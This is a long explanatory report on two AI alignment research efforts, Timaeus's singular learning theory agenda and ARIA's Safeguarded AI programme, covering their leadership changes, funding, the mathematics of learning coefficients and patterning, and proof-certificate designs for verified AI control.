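# Building organizations around one researcher's agenda: Timaeus and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

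## The two agendas, their originators and the organizations built for them

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, act as people intend. Much of its theoretical work is organized into agendas, which are connected sets of research questions and methods, each aimed at one route to safe AI. An agenda often begins with one researcher, its originator, and may stall if that person leaves or changes their mind. Since 2023, organizations have been built around two such agendas. Timaeus, a nonprofit, does alignment research using singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), grew out of the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), David "davidad" Dalrymple's 2022 proposal to use powerful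 AI only through explicit world models, written safety specifications and checked proofs.

The leadership of both changed in the first half of 2026. Davidad stepped down as director of Safeguarded AI after almost three years, and Nora Ammann, who had worked under him, took over, as ARIA reported in *Term-limited by design* (2026). In June the leaders of Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's body for testing and studying advanced AI, to found a much larger nonprofit. Its research directors report to one of the founders, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. Clark (2026) reported the launch under the name Sequent in the newsletter *Import AI 461* on 15 June. After two weeks the organization changed its name to Resolution because a formal-verification startup was already called Sequent, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

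### Depending on one person

Key-person dependence is the degree to which an agenda would stop, shrink or change its aim if one particular person left or changed their mind. An originator who stays but stops believing in part of the plan can alter an agenda as much as one who resigns. Something like this happened to Safeguarded AI late in 2025, while davidad still ran it. He concluded that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the programme had meant to pay a special team to develop, and ARIA called off the competition to choose that team. He gave his reasons in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

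An agenda needs people in four roles, and one person may fill all of them or only one. The source of ideas supplies the definitions, conjectures and open problems that others work on. The judge of good work decides which results count and which lines of research deserve another year. Resolution's founders, in discussing what AI systems still lack, wrote that the hardest part of mathematics "may be choosing good definitions", and that people acquire such judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring. A group could therefore lose its judge and keep producing papers for some time before anyone noticed that its choice of problems had got worse.

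Whoever controls the budget can redirect an agenda by signing different contracts, without persuading anyone. The public advocate attracts donors, recruits and sympathetic officials, and if a good one leaves, the effect may not be noticeable until the next grant is due.

Different remedies suit different roles. Textbooks and software can partly replace a person as a source of ideas, but they will not raise money. A succession plan can transfer a budget on a fixed date, but people pass on judgement slowly, by working together, if at all.

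### The people

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded SLT. Timaeus depends on his published theory but hardly on Watanabe himself. Its founding announcement credited him with the subject but did not list him among its staff, collaborators or advisers. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne whose earlier work was in algebraic geometry and mathematical logic, turned SLT towards alignment. Timaeus's founders wrote that he had established the research agenda to which they were contributing, which makes him the agenda's originator.

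Three other people signed the announcement, which Timaeus published on 22 October 2023. Jesse Hoogland, the executive director, had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology startup. Stan van Wingerden, who handled operations and finances, had the same degree and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who handled strategy and outreach, was a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics. Hoogland and van Wingerden later co-founded Resolution with Murfet, but Gietelink Oldenziel is not on its list of founders.

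Murfet's position in 2023 is less clear. The version of the announcement on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, lists a core team of three and names Murfet separately as the mathematician behind the agenda. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, he heads the core team as research director. In February 2024 Timaeus counted three core members, two research assistants and one research lead, and described Murfet's university group as a close collaborator. A year later, in its review of 2024, it put the founding team at four. Murfet most likely guided the research from Melbourne while keeping his university post.

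Murfet gave up that post in early 2025, when he "left academia to direct research at Timaeus", as he put it in *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Resolution's founders say the post was tenured. Murfet, who originated the agenda, thus committed himself fully to Timaeus more than a year after other people had founded it. By January 2026, according to a Timaeus job notice, its research scientists reported to him and its engineers to van Wingerden.

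Safeguarded AI formed around its originator, Davidad, from the start. He is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, he spent five years formulating a vision of how mathematics could guarantee trustworthy AI. He wrote the first programme thesis, ARIA's published statement of the programme's purpose. He also chose what to fund, subject to ARIA's executives, and spoke for the programme in public, so he began with all four roles. Timaeus divided these roles among more people. Murfet supplied most of the ideas and judgement, Hoogland handled donor enquiries, and van Wingerden looked after the finances.

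Ammann came to ARIA from PIBBSS, an initiative for interdisciplinary research on AI risk that she had co-founded and led since 2021. Her ARIA biography lists a background in complex systems, the philosophy of science, political theory and AI. In July 2024 she announced, in PIBBSS's *New Executive Team & Board*, that she was joining Safeguarded AI as technical specialist under davidad, the agenda's originator. She wrote that she had not considered leaving PIBBSS until he encouraged her to apply. Two colleagues took over her job there, and almost two years later she succeeded davidad at Safeguarded AI.

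The two agendas draw on overlapping groups of people. Davidad was one of two advisers Timaeus named at its launch, and Gietelink Oldenziel joined the PIBBSS board when Ammann stepped down as director. This overlap is a practical difficulty for an organization that hopes to make its leaders replaceable, since the replacements may already hold key posts in neighbouring organizations.

### A charity on grants and a programme with an end date

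Timaeus began without a charity of its own. Its legal home was Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, meaning an established nonprofit that receives and accounts for money on a project's behalf. Its first funding was a $142,000 grant through Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers direct money to projects. Four people led that grant, including Evan Hubinger, the other adviser. The founders said they could use another $500,000 and hoped to raise $1 million to $5 million in spring 2024. By early 2025 they had a staff of eight and about $2.5 million for the year.

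An organization of this kind has no fixed end date and no assured income. Its own staff do much of the research, so a handful of employees hold much of the working knowledge of the agenda, and a few of them can decide to change its direction or merge it into something else.

ARIA borrowed its model from the American defence research agency ARPA, now DARPA. A programme director typically serves three years, with a possible two-year extension. The director designs a programme, sets its technical goals and cuts projects that are not working. Outside teams do most of the research. ARIA's *Funded projects*, a list from September 2026, includes groups at Edinburgh, Oxford, Pisa and Tallinn, and researchers with no institution.

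A director's influence on the work is visible in how the funding is divided. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) set out a budget of £59 million over four years and a first call worth £3.5 million for the tooling area, which builds the mathematical languages and software. For the applications area, ARIA chose nine teams across the country, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The machine-learning area was instead to be led by a single team or entity with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a listing of the call. ARIA later cancelled this competition. Under Ammann, the programme has moved to funding mid-sized teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of a cybersecurity call, lists between £2.5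 million and £3.5 million for each team.

Under this arrangement, the director can change without disrupting the researchers' work. When Ammann took over, ARIA told the tooling teams that their contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. But the teams have no common employer and no obligation to pursue davidad's agenda after their contracts end. ARIA writes that its programmes are "designed to outlive their founders", which is true of this one so far. The programmes also have fixed terms. Safeguarded AI launched in 2024 for four years, so unless ARIA renews the funding, it will end in 2028, about two years after davidad's directorship ended.

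Resolution is a nonprofit like Timaeus, but it operates on a larger scale and has more than one agenda. Its founders want the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes Resolution's first large gift, in which a philanthropic funder gives $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Besides SLT, Resolution pursues agent foundations, the theoretical study of minds and agents. A team of five has joined to continue that work, as the team's leader, Gillen, announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*.

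### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

| Date | SLT and Timaeus | OAA and Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | Davidad publishes the OAA proposal |
| 2023 | Planning for Timaeus starts in June; its founders announce it on 22 October | Davidad begins almost three years as programme director, by ARIA's count |
| Early 2024 | Timaeus reports a team of six | ARIA publishes davidad's programme thesis (v1) |
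| July 2024 | | Ammann announces her move from PIBBSS to ARIA |
| Early 2025 | Murfet leaves his university post to direct research; Timaeus has eight staff | |
| April 2025 | | The University of Oxford announces its share of the nine applications projects |
| June 2025 | | DevelopmentAid lists the £18 million machine-learning call |
| November 2025 | | Davidad explains to ARIA why the machine-learning award will not go ahead |
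| By 30 April 2026 | | Ammann succeeds davidad, who becomes technical advisor |
| May 2026 | | ARIA publishes Ammann's programme thesis (v2) |
| June 2026 | Timaeus's leaders and AISI researchers launch Sequent, then rename it Resolution | |
| Mid to late 2026 | Resolution announces its $160 million grant; the agent foundations team joins | ARIA backs eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million; a further call has a cut-off of 31 October |

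### Reduced or moved

When a key person leaves, the agenda may continue as before, continue with a changed aim, stop, or move with the person to their next job. A changed aim can be hard to recognize because organizations tend to present a new direction as the old mission. When ARIA announced Ammann's appointment, it said the core mission "remains the same". In May it published *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, which sets out the ambition to verify software and other systems as fast as AI agents can now produce them. One workable test is whether success under the new plan would also have counted as success under the old one.

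An agenda can outlast its originator yet become just as dependent on a successor, the person the researchers report to, or a funder. Its dependence has shrunk if no single person or funder is now as hard to replace as the originator was. Ammann holds the same office that davidad held, and one agency still funds the whole programme. At Resolution, the research directors have substantial autonomy but all report to Irving. Coefficient Giving is the sole funder to start with, though the founders mean to raise money from several sources later.

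The events of 2026 test whether the two agendas can survive without their originators, but less severely than a complete break would have. Davidad still advises the programme he left. Murfet changed organizations and took his agenda with him, along with Hoogland, van Wingerden and other Timaeus researchers, so nobody has yet seen how the alignment work on SLT would fare without him. Existing contracts and grants could also fund either agenda for a year or so after its originator left, so a change in its aims would be visible well before a collapse.

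## Singular learning theory: turning specialist mathematics into methods others can use

Before 2023, few alignment researchers had heard of singular learning theory. The main source was Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, which is hard to follow without a mathematics degree. If other people can learn the theory, run its measurements and interpret the results, Timaeus's agenda depends less on Murfet.

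### Why flatter solutions win

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its training examples. In classical statistical models, each setting of the parameters gives a different function, and the loss rises in every direction from the best setting, like the sides of a bowl. Statisticians call these models regular. Neural networks are singular, which means roughly that many different settings give the same function. Suppose a network's output depends on two of its parameters only through their product. Then values of 2 and 3 give the same output as values of 1 and 6, and the best settings form a curve instead of a single point.

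Watanabe worked out how this redundancy affects Bayesian learning, in which a learner spreads probability over all possible settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. The resulting distribution is the posterior. His central formula concerns the free energy, F, of a region of settings, which is the negative logarithm of the region's weight in the posterior. The lower the free energy, the more probable the region. Around a solution with loss L per example, after n examples,

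F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The first term measures how badly the model fits the data. The second penalizes complexity through λ, the learning coefficient. λ is d/2 in a regular model with d parameters but can be much smaller in a singular model, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complex a trained network is.

Geometrically, λ describes how quickly the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as the permitted loss falls. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined it for a single trained network, using the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, this volume is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time ε halves.

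Suppose a model has a single parameter w and two solutions, one where the loss rises as w² and one where it rises as w⁴. To stay within 0.0001 of the minimum, w can move by 0.01 either way in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. These distances are the square root and the fourth root of the tolerance, so λ is 1/2 for the first solution and 1/4 for the flatter one. With 10,000 examples, log n is about 9.2, so the penalties, λ log n, are about 4.6 and 2.3. If both solutions fit the data equally well, the flatter one is about ten times as probable. The sharper one is more probable only if its loss is lower by more than about 0.00023 per example, which is 2.3 divided by 10,000.

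More data can reverse the result, because nL grows faster than log n. Suppose the sharper solution's loss is lower by 0.0001 per example. At 10,000 examples, this reduces its free energy by 1 unit, which is less than its extra penalty of 2.3. At 100,000 examples, the reduction is 10 units, against an extra penalty of 2.9. Around 25,000 examples, the posterior moves from the simple solution to the more accurate and more complex one. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with freezing or boiling.

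### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from the loss of networks near the trained one:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Here L(w*) is the loss of the trained network and E[L(w)] is the average loss of settings sampled around it. Settings with lower loss are sampled more often, but β weakens this bias so that the samples spread out. In the example above, nβ is about 1,086. The sampled settings have an average loss about 0.00046 above the minimum for w² and 0.00023 above it for w⁴, and multiplying these differences by 1,086 gives back 1/2 and 1/4.

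The samples come from an algorithm called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the trained network and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move downhill on the loss for a small batch of data, a pull back towards the starting point and random noise. The researcher averages the losses along the path, subtracts the starting loss and multiplies by nβ. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, so the method is practical for large networks.

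Lau and colleagues checked the estimates on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true value is known from theory, and found them accurate. When they trained an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, which practitioners already knew to help, produced lower LLCs and better accuracy on new images. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that LLC estimates closely track how far one can compress the Pythia models, an open family of language models released with snapshots from throughout their training.

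### The bet on stages of training

At its launch, Timaeus bet that phase transitions organize learning in real networks. If a capability forms in a transition, the geometry of the loss should change at the same time, and a researcher tracking the LLC could notice the change without knowing in advance what to look for. The founders called this approach developmental interpretability and hoped it would lead to tools for preventing dangerous capabilities and values from developing. They said the strongest criticism they knew of was that nobody yet knew how common such transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment.

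A reader of the announcement asked whether anyone had established phase transitions outside toy networks. One of the researchers replied that the term covers two things. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior jumps between solutions as the number of examples grows, as in the calculation above. In a dynamical transition, a network's loss levels off, drops and levels off again during ordinary training. Watanabe's theory covers only the Bayesian kind, and the connection between the two kinds is a hypothesis. Measuring a higher LLC after the drop than before can support the hypothesis, because it means the network has moved from a simple solution to a more accurate, complex one, as the formula predicts. The researcher conceded that Bayesian transitions in networks of realistic size were "not established yet".

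In 2024 Hoogland, Murfet and four colleagues applied the idea to small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Carroll, a co-author, summarized the paper as showing that in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, emerges in discrete stages that show up in the local geometry of the loss. The language model had two layers and about 3 million parameters. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists its five stages. The model first learns common pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words), then longer patterns. In the third and fourth stages it forms the two kinds of attention head that make up an induction circuit, which lets it continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. The geometry showed that the model was changing, but the researchers needed other methods to find out how, and even with those they could not determine the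 main change in the fifth stage.

### Lectures, code and papers

Before Timaeus existed, Carroll had begun explaining the theory to alignment researchers in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. In June 2023 mathematicians and alignment researchers met in Berkeley for a summit on SLT and alignment, and the organizers put recordings of the lectures online. That summer Gietelink Oldenziel and his future colleagues at Timaeus published the agenda as a post, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. In August the paper by Lau and colleagues gave programmers the estimator, along with pseudocode and an appendix of advice on running it.

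Timaeus kept this going with online seminars, a Discord server and further conferences. It also released devinterp, an open-source Python package that runs the sampling, so users don't have to write the algorithm themselves. In May 2024 Murfet explained the programme at length in episode 31 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, covering how to estimate the LLC, open problems and the risk that SLT might speed up AI capabilities. By July 2026 Timaeus had shared 1,943 models on Hugging Face, a public repository, including series of small transformers with different numbers of layers or attention heads.

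Timaeus's own hiring suggests that the material worked. Early in 2025 it advertised for researchers and engineers and wrote that in-depth familiarity with SLT was "not required". It wanted people who could run experiments, and evidently expected to teach them the theory or manage without it. The research lead, who would design new directions, needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and a record of leading projects.

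### From measuring networks to shaping them

The work of 2025 and 2026 relies less on the LLC as a single number and more on susceptibilities, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to an outside influence. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced them for neural networks. A susceptibility answers the question of how some measured property of a network would change if the training data contained slightly more of a particular example. The property might be how much loss one attention head adds when its weights vary. In symbols,

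χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L],

where φ is the measured property, ℓ is the loss on that example and L is the average loss. The covariance is taken over the same kind of nearby samples as the LLC estimate, so nobody has to retrain the network to find the answer.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. Tokens that follow their context for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities, and an automatic clustering method found 510 interpretable groups, such as words that open a sentence or brackets that follow the name of a function. The groups also remained clustered in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Half of the groups matched features that other researchers had found in a related model larger than Pythia-14M, using sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for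 breaking a network's activity into recurring parts. This overlap is good evidence that the method picks up real structure. For the other half, the evidence is mostly that people find the groups easy to interpret.

A closely related method traces a network's behaviour back to its training data. Older techniques, called influence functions, require inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which has no inverse in a singular network. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the inversion with a covariance over sampled networks. They tested the method by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of the data and comparing actual losses with predicted ones. It matched EK-FAC, the best established technique, but took about five times as long on these small networks.

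The new method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models Kreer and colleagues tried, which were from the same Pythia suite. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much computation, so they compared only the methods' computational requirements there, and nobody has measured the new method's accuracy at that scale. They did check its predictions by retraining one smaller language model, Pythia-14M, where it did worse than EK-FAC.

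In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reversed the calculation by choosing a desired change in the network and solving for the change in training data that should produce it. In one experiment, transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly formed. Every training example was consistent with both a nesting rule, under which a string is correct if its parentheses nest properly, and a counting rule, under which it is correct if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The training data contained no strings like "))((", for which the two rules give different answers. Without intervention, most of the networks learned the counting rule.

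Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to predict which examples would make one rule more complex to represent than the other. They made more of these examples and trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset. The original networks had rejected the badly nested strings that separate the rules 31% of the time on average. Extra strings that are almost nested lowered this to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count. Extra strings with almost equal numbers raised it to about 50%. This second change was in the intended direction, but for a reason the theory had not predicted. Wang and Murfet had expected the dataset to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions, with the larger drop for nesting.

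The first practical use came in September 2026, when Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) worked on reward models in *Patterning in Practice*. Reward models score answers so that developers can train chatbots to give better ones, but they tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 74,508 pairs of better and worse answers. They then computed a new weight for each pair and trained the model again. On the hard part of a benchmark, where the worse answer has the more impressive style, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five runs. On the easy part, where style favours the better answer, it fell by almost the same amount. The new model therefore relied less on style, but its overall score barely changed.

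As a side effect, accuracy fell from 96% to 52% on the easy part of the benchmark's category of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, the researchers could look for the cause among the pairs. They found 2,112 in which the worse answer was a short refusal, and resetting those pairs' weights to normal removed about two-thirds of the damage. The same weights also raised accuracy on the hard part by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model of a different design.

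These numbers warrant some caution because the researchers used the benchmark both to choose the weights and to score the result, and consulted their second benchmark when choosing settings. Computing the susceptibilities also took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors. A competing method that needs no retraining has a reported gain of 13.2 points on another model. The argument for patterning is that it can in principle correct any fault a benchmark can measure, and that researchers can inspect its weights pair by pair.

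According to Ji, Wang and Sun's *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), researchers had by November 2026 applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to the 9-billion-parameter reward model. The work on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma only reused weights from its smaller related model. In its 2025 job advertisement, Timaeus sought an engineer to scale experiments to around 100 billion parameters.

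### Objections and replies

A month after Timaeus launched, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argued that the theory explains little about the most important question, how a network will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters that can represent polynomials up to the fourth degree. SLT fully applies to this learner, yet its parameters can be arranged so that λ is lower for a function most people would consider an implausible guess than for a simple one. In Skalse's view, SLT guarantees good generalization only relative to preferences already built into the model, which is "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand".

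Murfet replied in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting within a given model, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than it needs can generalize at all, provided that ordinary training resembles Bayesian learning closely enough. He agreed that SLT was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data, and said that he had met people at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere who believed it already had. He accepted that some of the expository posts had not done enough to prevent this misunderstanding.

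In turn, Skalse conceded that the polynomial example was pathological, that a low λ probably does go with simplicity in real networks, and that SLT would probably help to explain phase transitions, where Murfet also saw its value. By the end they disagreed about very little of the mathematics, but Skalse's main objection stood. The objection matters for alignment because a system that behaves well in training may have learned any of several rules, and developers need to know which. The parentheses experiment shows that researchers can sometimes influence which rule a network learns without a full theory of what determines it. But Wang and Murfet already knew both rules and had trained networks that followed each one, whereas nobody has a list of the rules a frontier model might have learned.

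Dmitry Vaintrob, who has published work using the LLC, raised a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Watanabe's formula holds in the limit of infinite data for a fixed number of parameters, but real networks have so many parameters that they may never get near that limit. The theory also assumes that redundancies are exact, while those in real networks are usually approximate. Vaintrob compares SLT to the harmonic oscillator in physics, an idealized model that is very useful for understanding systems it does not describe exactly.

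On this view, Timaeus's experiments are valuable, but they measure general thermodynamic quantities that would make sense even if the geometry of singularities explained nothing. If so, that would help the agenda's independence, because a newcomer could use susceptibilities with some statistical physics and very little algebraic geometry.

Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, provide the most thorough outside test. They identified the parts of Pythia-1B that complete nested brackets by disabling components and observing the effect, then measured the geometry of all 144 components at 154 points in training. At the end of training, components with higher LLC estimates tended to be those whose removal mattered more, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not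 identified the circuit separately. Over the course of training, changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in its importance at 0.51, but much of this came from a trend shared by the whole model.

They also found that, at standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the original network. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values strongly enough to prevent this produced an estimate that depended on the pull and hardly on the data. When Ji and colleagues confined the samples to a region where predictions stayed the same, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. At one setting, the correction beyond curvature was about 0.03%. This supports Vaintrob's doubts about how much the singular part of the theory contributes in practice, though the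 evidence comes from one model and one artificial task.

### What others can do without Murfet

A competent programmer can now learn the free-energy formula from freely available material, estimate the LLC of a modest network and reproduce the basic experiments. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) drew on published papers and LessWrong posts to study networks that suddenly begin to generalize long after memorizing their data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a newer tool, Bayesian influence functions, to detect unusual behaviour, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies another, susceptibilities, to physics. Skalse, who thanked Carroll for posts that helped with the basics, learned enough to construct a counterexample that Murfet took seriously.

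Written instructions are least useful for tuning the sampler. The grokking study had to tune the step size, the strength of the pull and the number of steps to keep the estimates stable. Kreer and colleagues write that nobody has a rigorous way to choose such settings, which partly define what the method measures. For now, people learn to choose them by trial and error or from someone who has done it. Several people at Timaeus have done this, so the skill does not depend on Murfet in particular, but a new group would need time to acquire it.

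Murfet's judgement has mattered most in deciding what to measure and why it would help alignment. The plan in 2023 was to detect phase transitions, but by 2026 the leading idea was to choose training data that produces a desired internal structure. Murfet co-wrote the papers that introduced susceptibilities and patterning, as well as much of the theory behind them. He was also the person who could say with authority, in the exchange with Skalse, which claims the mathematics supported.

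Bayesian influence functions are the best evidence that others can devise methods too. According to the paper, Hoogland conceived the project, derived the method and led the work, while Murfet gave feedback. But Hoogland had by then worked alongside Murfet for about two years and had co-written the first paper on susceptibilities, so this is a case of learning more from a colleague than from published material. Ji and colleagues had not worked with Murfet in this way. They diagnosed a fault in the standard sampler, built a replacement and proposed their own measures of a component's role. Their paper appeared only in November 2026, so it is too early to know whether Murfet's group will adopt any of their work.

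## The Open Agency Architecture: turning a forum post into funded research areas

Timaeus built on a theory that Watanabe had already set out in a book, but Safeguarded AI started from a forum post, and much of the mathematics it called for did not exist. In the post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), davidad sketched a way to use very powerful AI safely and labelled it an "early draft". Before others could pursue the idea without him, they had to understand it, and someone had to develop the missing mathematics.

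### The design, step by step

Davidad wanted an AI system capable enough to protect the world from dangerous AI without causing a catastrophe itself. The name "Open Agency Architecture" follows the open agency model of Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher who had argued against merging planning, decision-making, execution and auditing into "a single opaque process". Davidad likewise split the work into parts that people could inspect.

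The first step is to build the world model. AI systems propose pieces of a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, and people review each piece much as programmers review one another's code. Some of the AI systems search for sequences of events that the model allows but that would astonish an expert, since these may point to a mistake. Version-control software records every change, who has approved it and where the reviewers disagree.

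Next, people agree on a safety specification, written in the language of the world model. AI systems help with this too, partly by finding outcomes that would satisfy the current draft but that people would hate. Davidad wanted the specification to be a cautious property that would rule out some of the worst outcomes and leave everyone at least as well off materially as before. He compared it to laws that draw bright lines around harmful acts, and did not think anyone needed to write down all of human values.

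Developers then train an AI inside the world model to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that meets the specification. A simulator keeps testing the policy against ways it could go wrong. A separate program checks a proof that the policy stays within the agreed limits. AI can speed up the search for this proof but can't influence what the checker accepts, so nobody has to trust the AI or understand the policy. If a policy passes, the people affected receive a report on it and decide together whether to deploy it. A deployed policy runs only for a fixed period, possibly decades.

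Davidad listed the hypotheses the plan depends on. People must be able to understand a world model accurate enough for the task, some set of features in that model must reliably indicate safety, and checking the proofs must become practical soon enough to matter. He cited MuZero, a game-playing system that learns a model of its game and plans within it, as evidence that modelling can be separated from planning, though he noted that its developers had not tried to make the model readable. He expected a false hypothesis to result in "a flop rather than a catastrophe", because people would discover the error before deployment.

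### A small proof certificate

The design needs proofs that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a robot starts three steps from the edge of a cliff. Each turn, its controller tries to move it one step further away, but the ground is slippery, and the robot has a 1 in 11 chance of sliding one step towards the edge instead. The specification allows at most a 0.1% chance that the robot ever reaches the edge.

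Simulations cannot settle the matter, because the robot may walk for an unlimited time. A certificate can. It is a formula that gives each position a danger score, V = 10^−d, where d is the distance from the edge in steps. The score is 0.001 at the start and 1 at the edge, and it is never negative. From any distance d, the average score after the next step is

(1/11) × 10^−(d−1) + (10/11) × 10^−(d+1) = 10^−d,

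which is the same as before. From the starting position, for example, the score rises to 0.01 with a probability of 1 in 11 and otherwise falls to 0.0001, and these average out at 0.001.

If a very large number of such robots walk, and each stops if it reaches the edge, their average score is still 0.001, however long they walk. Every robot at the edge has a score of 1, and no robot has a score below 0, so at most one robot in a thousand can be at the edge, or the average would be higher.

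The checker only has to confirm that the score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. For a machine with hundreds of variables and a neural network in control, finding a suitable formula can be extremely hard, and the formula may itself be a neural network trained for the purpose. The checker's task is the same in principle, but it has to cover far more states.

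Davidad also wanted world models to allow for ignorance. For example, the robot's designers might know only that the chance of a slip is at most 1 in 11. The average score stays level or falls for every value in that range, so one certificate covers them all. Davidad's world model is likewise a large set of models, and a policy passes only if the guarantee holds for all of them.

### Other people explain the plan

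Readers found the post difficult. One summarized the part he understood and told davidad that, if the central idea worked, there should be a much smaller example of it working. Davidad agreed and said this was on his list of things to demonstrate.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, published by Kolly and Segerie in April 2023, gave the most detailed explanation. They wrote that the plan took extensive knowledge to understand and that the public explanations were insufficient. They had to piece together their account from discussions with davidad, who then proofread it. Someone who had spent more than 20 hours with him over two months added in the comments that davidad had "cached answers" to a surprising number of detailed technical questions. The commenter meant this as praise, but it also suggests that in 2023 the quickest way to learn how the plan worked was to ask davidad.

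Kolly and Segerie had mentioned a version of the video game Super Mario as a possible small working example. A later review of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* complained that after two years nobody had published one, and gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending agendas of this kind to policymakers. With a prototype, others could have changed a part and watched what happened, which another essay would not have let them do.

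*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper from May 2024, did more to separate the idea from davidad. He was the first of its 17 authors, who included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They reduced the approach to a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For each component, they compared methods from weak to very demanding. They presented guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches, so a researcher could work on it while rejecting davidad's preferred mathematics. Ammann and Skalse, the critic of SLT, were also authors, as was Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who went on to lead one of ARIA's theory projects.

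### From a post to a programme

By then davidad had a budget. He published the first version of his programme thesis at ARIA in February 2024, and in March he added a note to the old post saying that the thesis had largely replaced it. In April, *Open Agency Architecture*, a wiki entry by Lakin, Leventov and niplav, still named a different organization, Atlas Computing, as the intended home of OAA.

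In the thesis, which ARIA revised later in 2024, davidad began with the limits of existing safety tests. Evaluators ask a model a finite set of questions, or have skilled people try to provoke it into bad behaviour. These tests can reveal a problem, but if evaluators find none, they learn little about the situations they did not try. Davidad wanted a bound that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions. To get one, he proposed a gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI's output through only when it comes with a valid proof certificate.

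The immediate goal, more modest than in 2022, was to demonstrate the method in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment might be worth billions of pounds. Davidad still hoped this would lead to something larger. He used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that rival AI developers could agree to use their strongest systems only behind such safeguards if the route to safety took less than 15 years and earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would earn in the meantime.

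He divided the programme into three areas, each of which was to answer a particular doubt.

| Area | The doubt | What the area was to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can define formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A modelling language, a database with a proof checker, and an interface for experts who are not mathematicians |
| Machine learning | AI that comes with such proofs could not compete economically | AI assistants that write models and search for proofs, and a certified controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation |
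| Applications | Nobody would use it even if it worked | A system that some organization keeps in everyday use |

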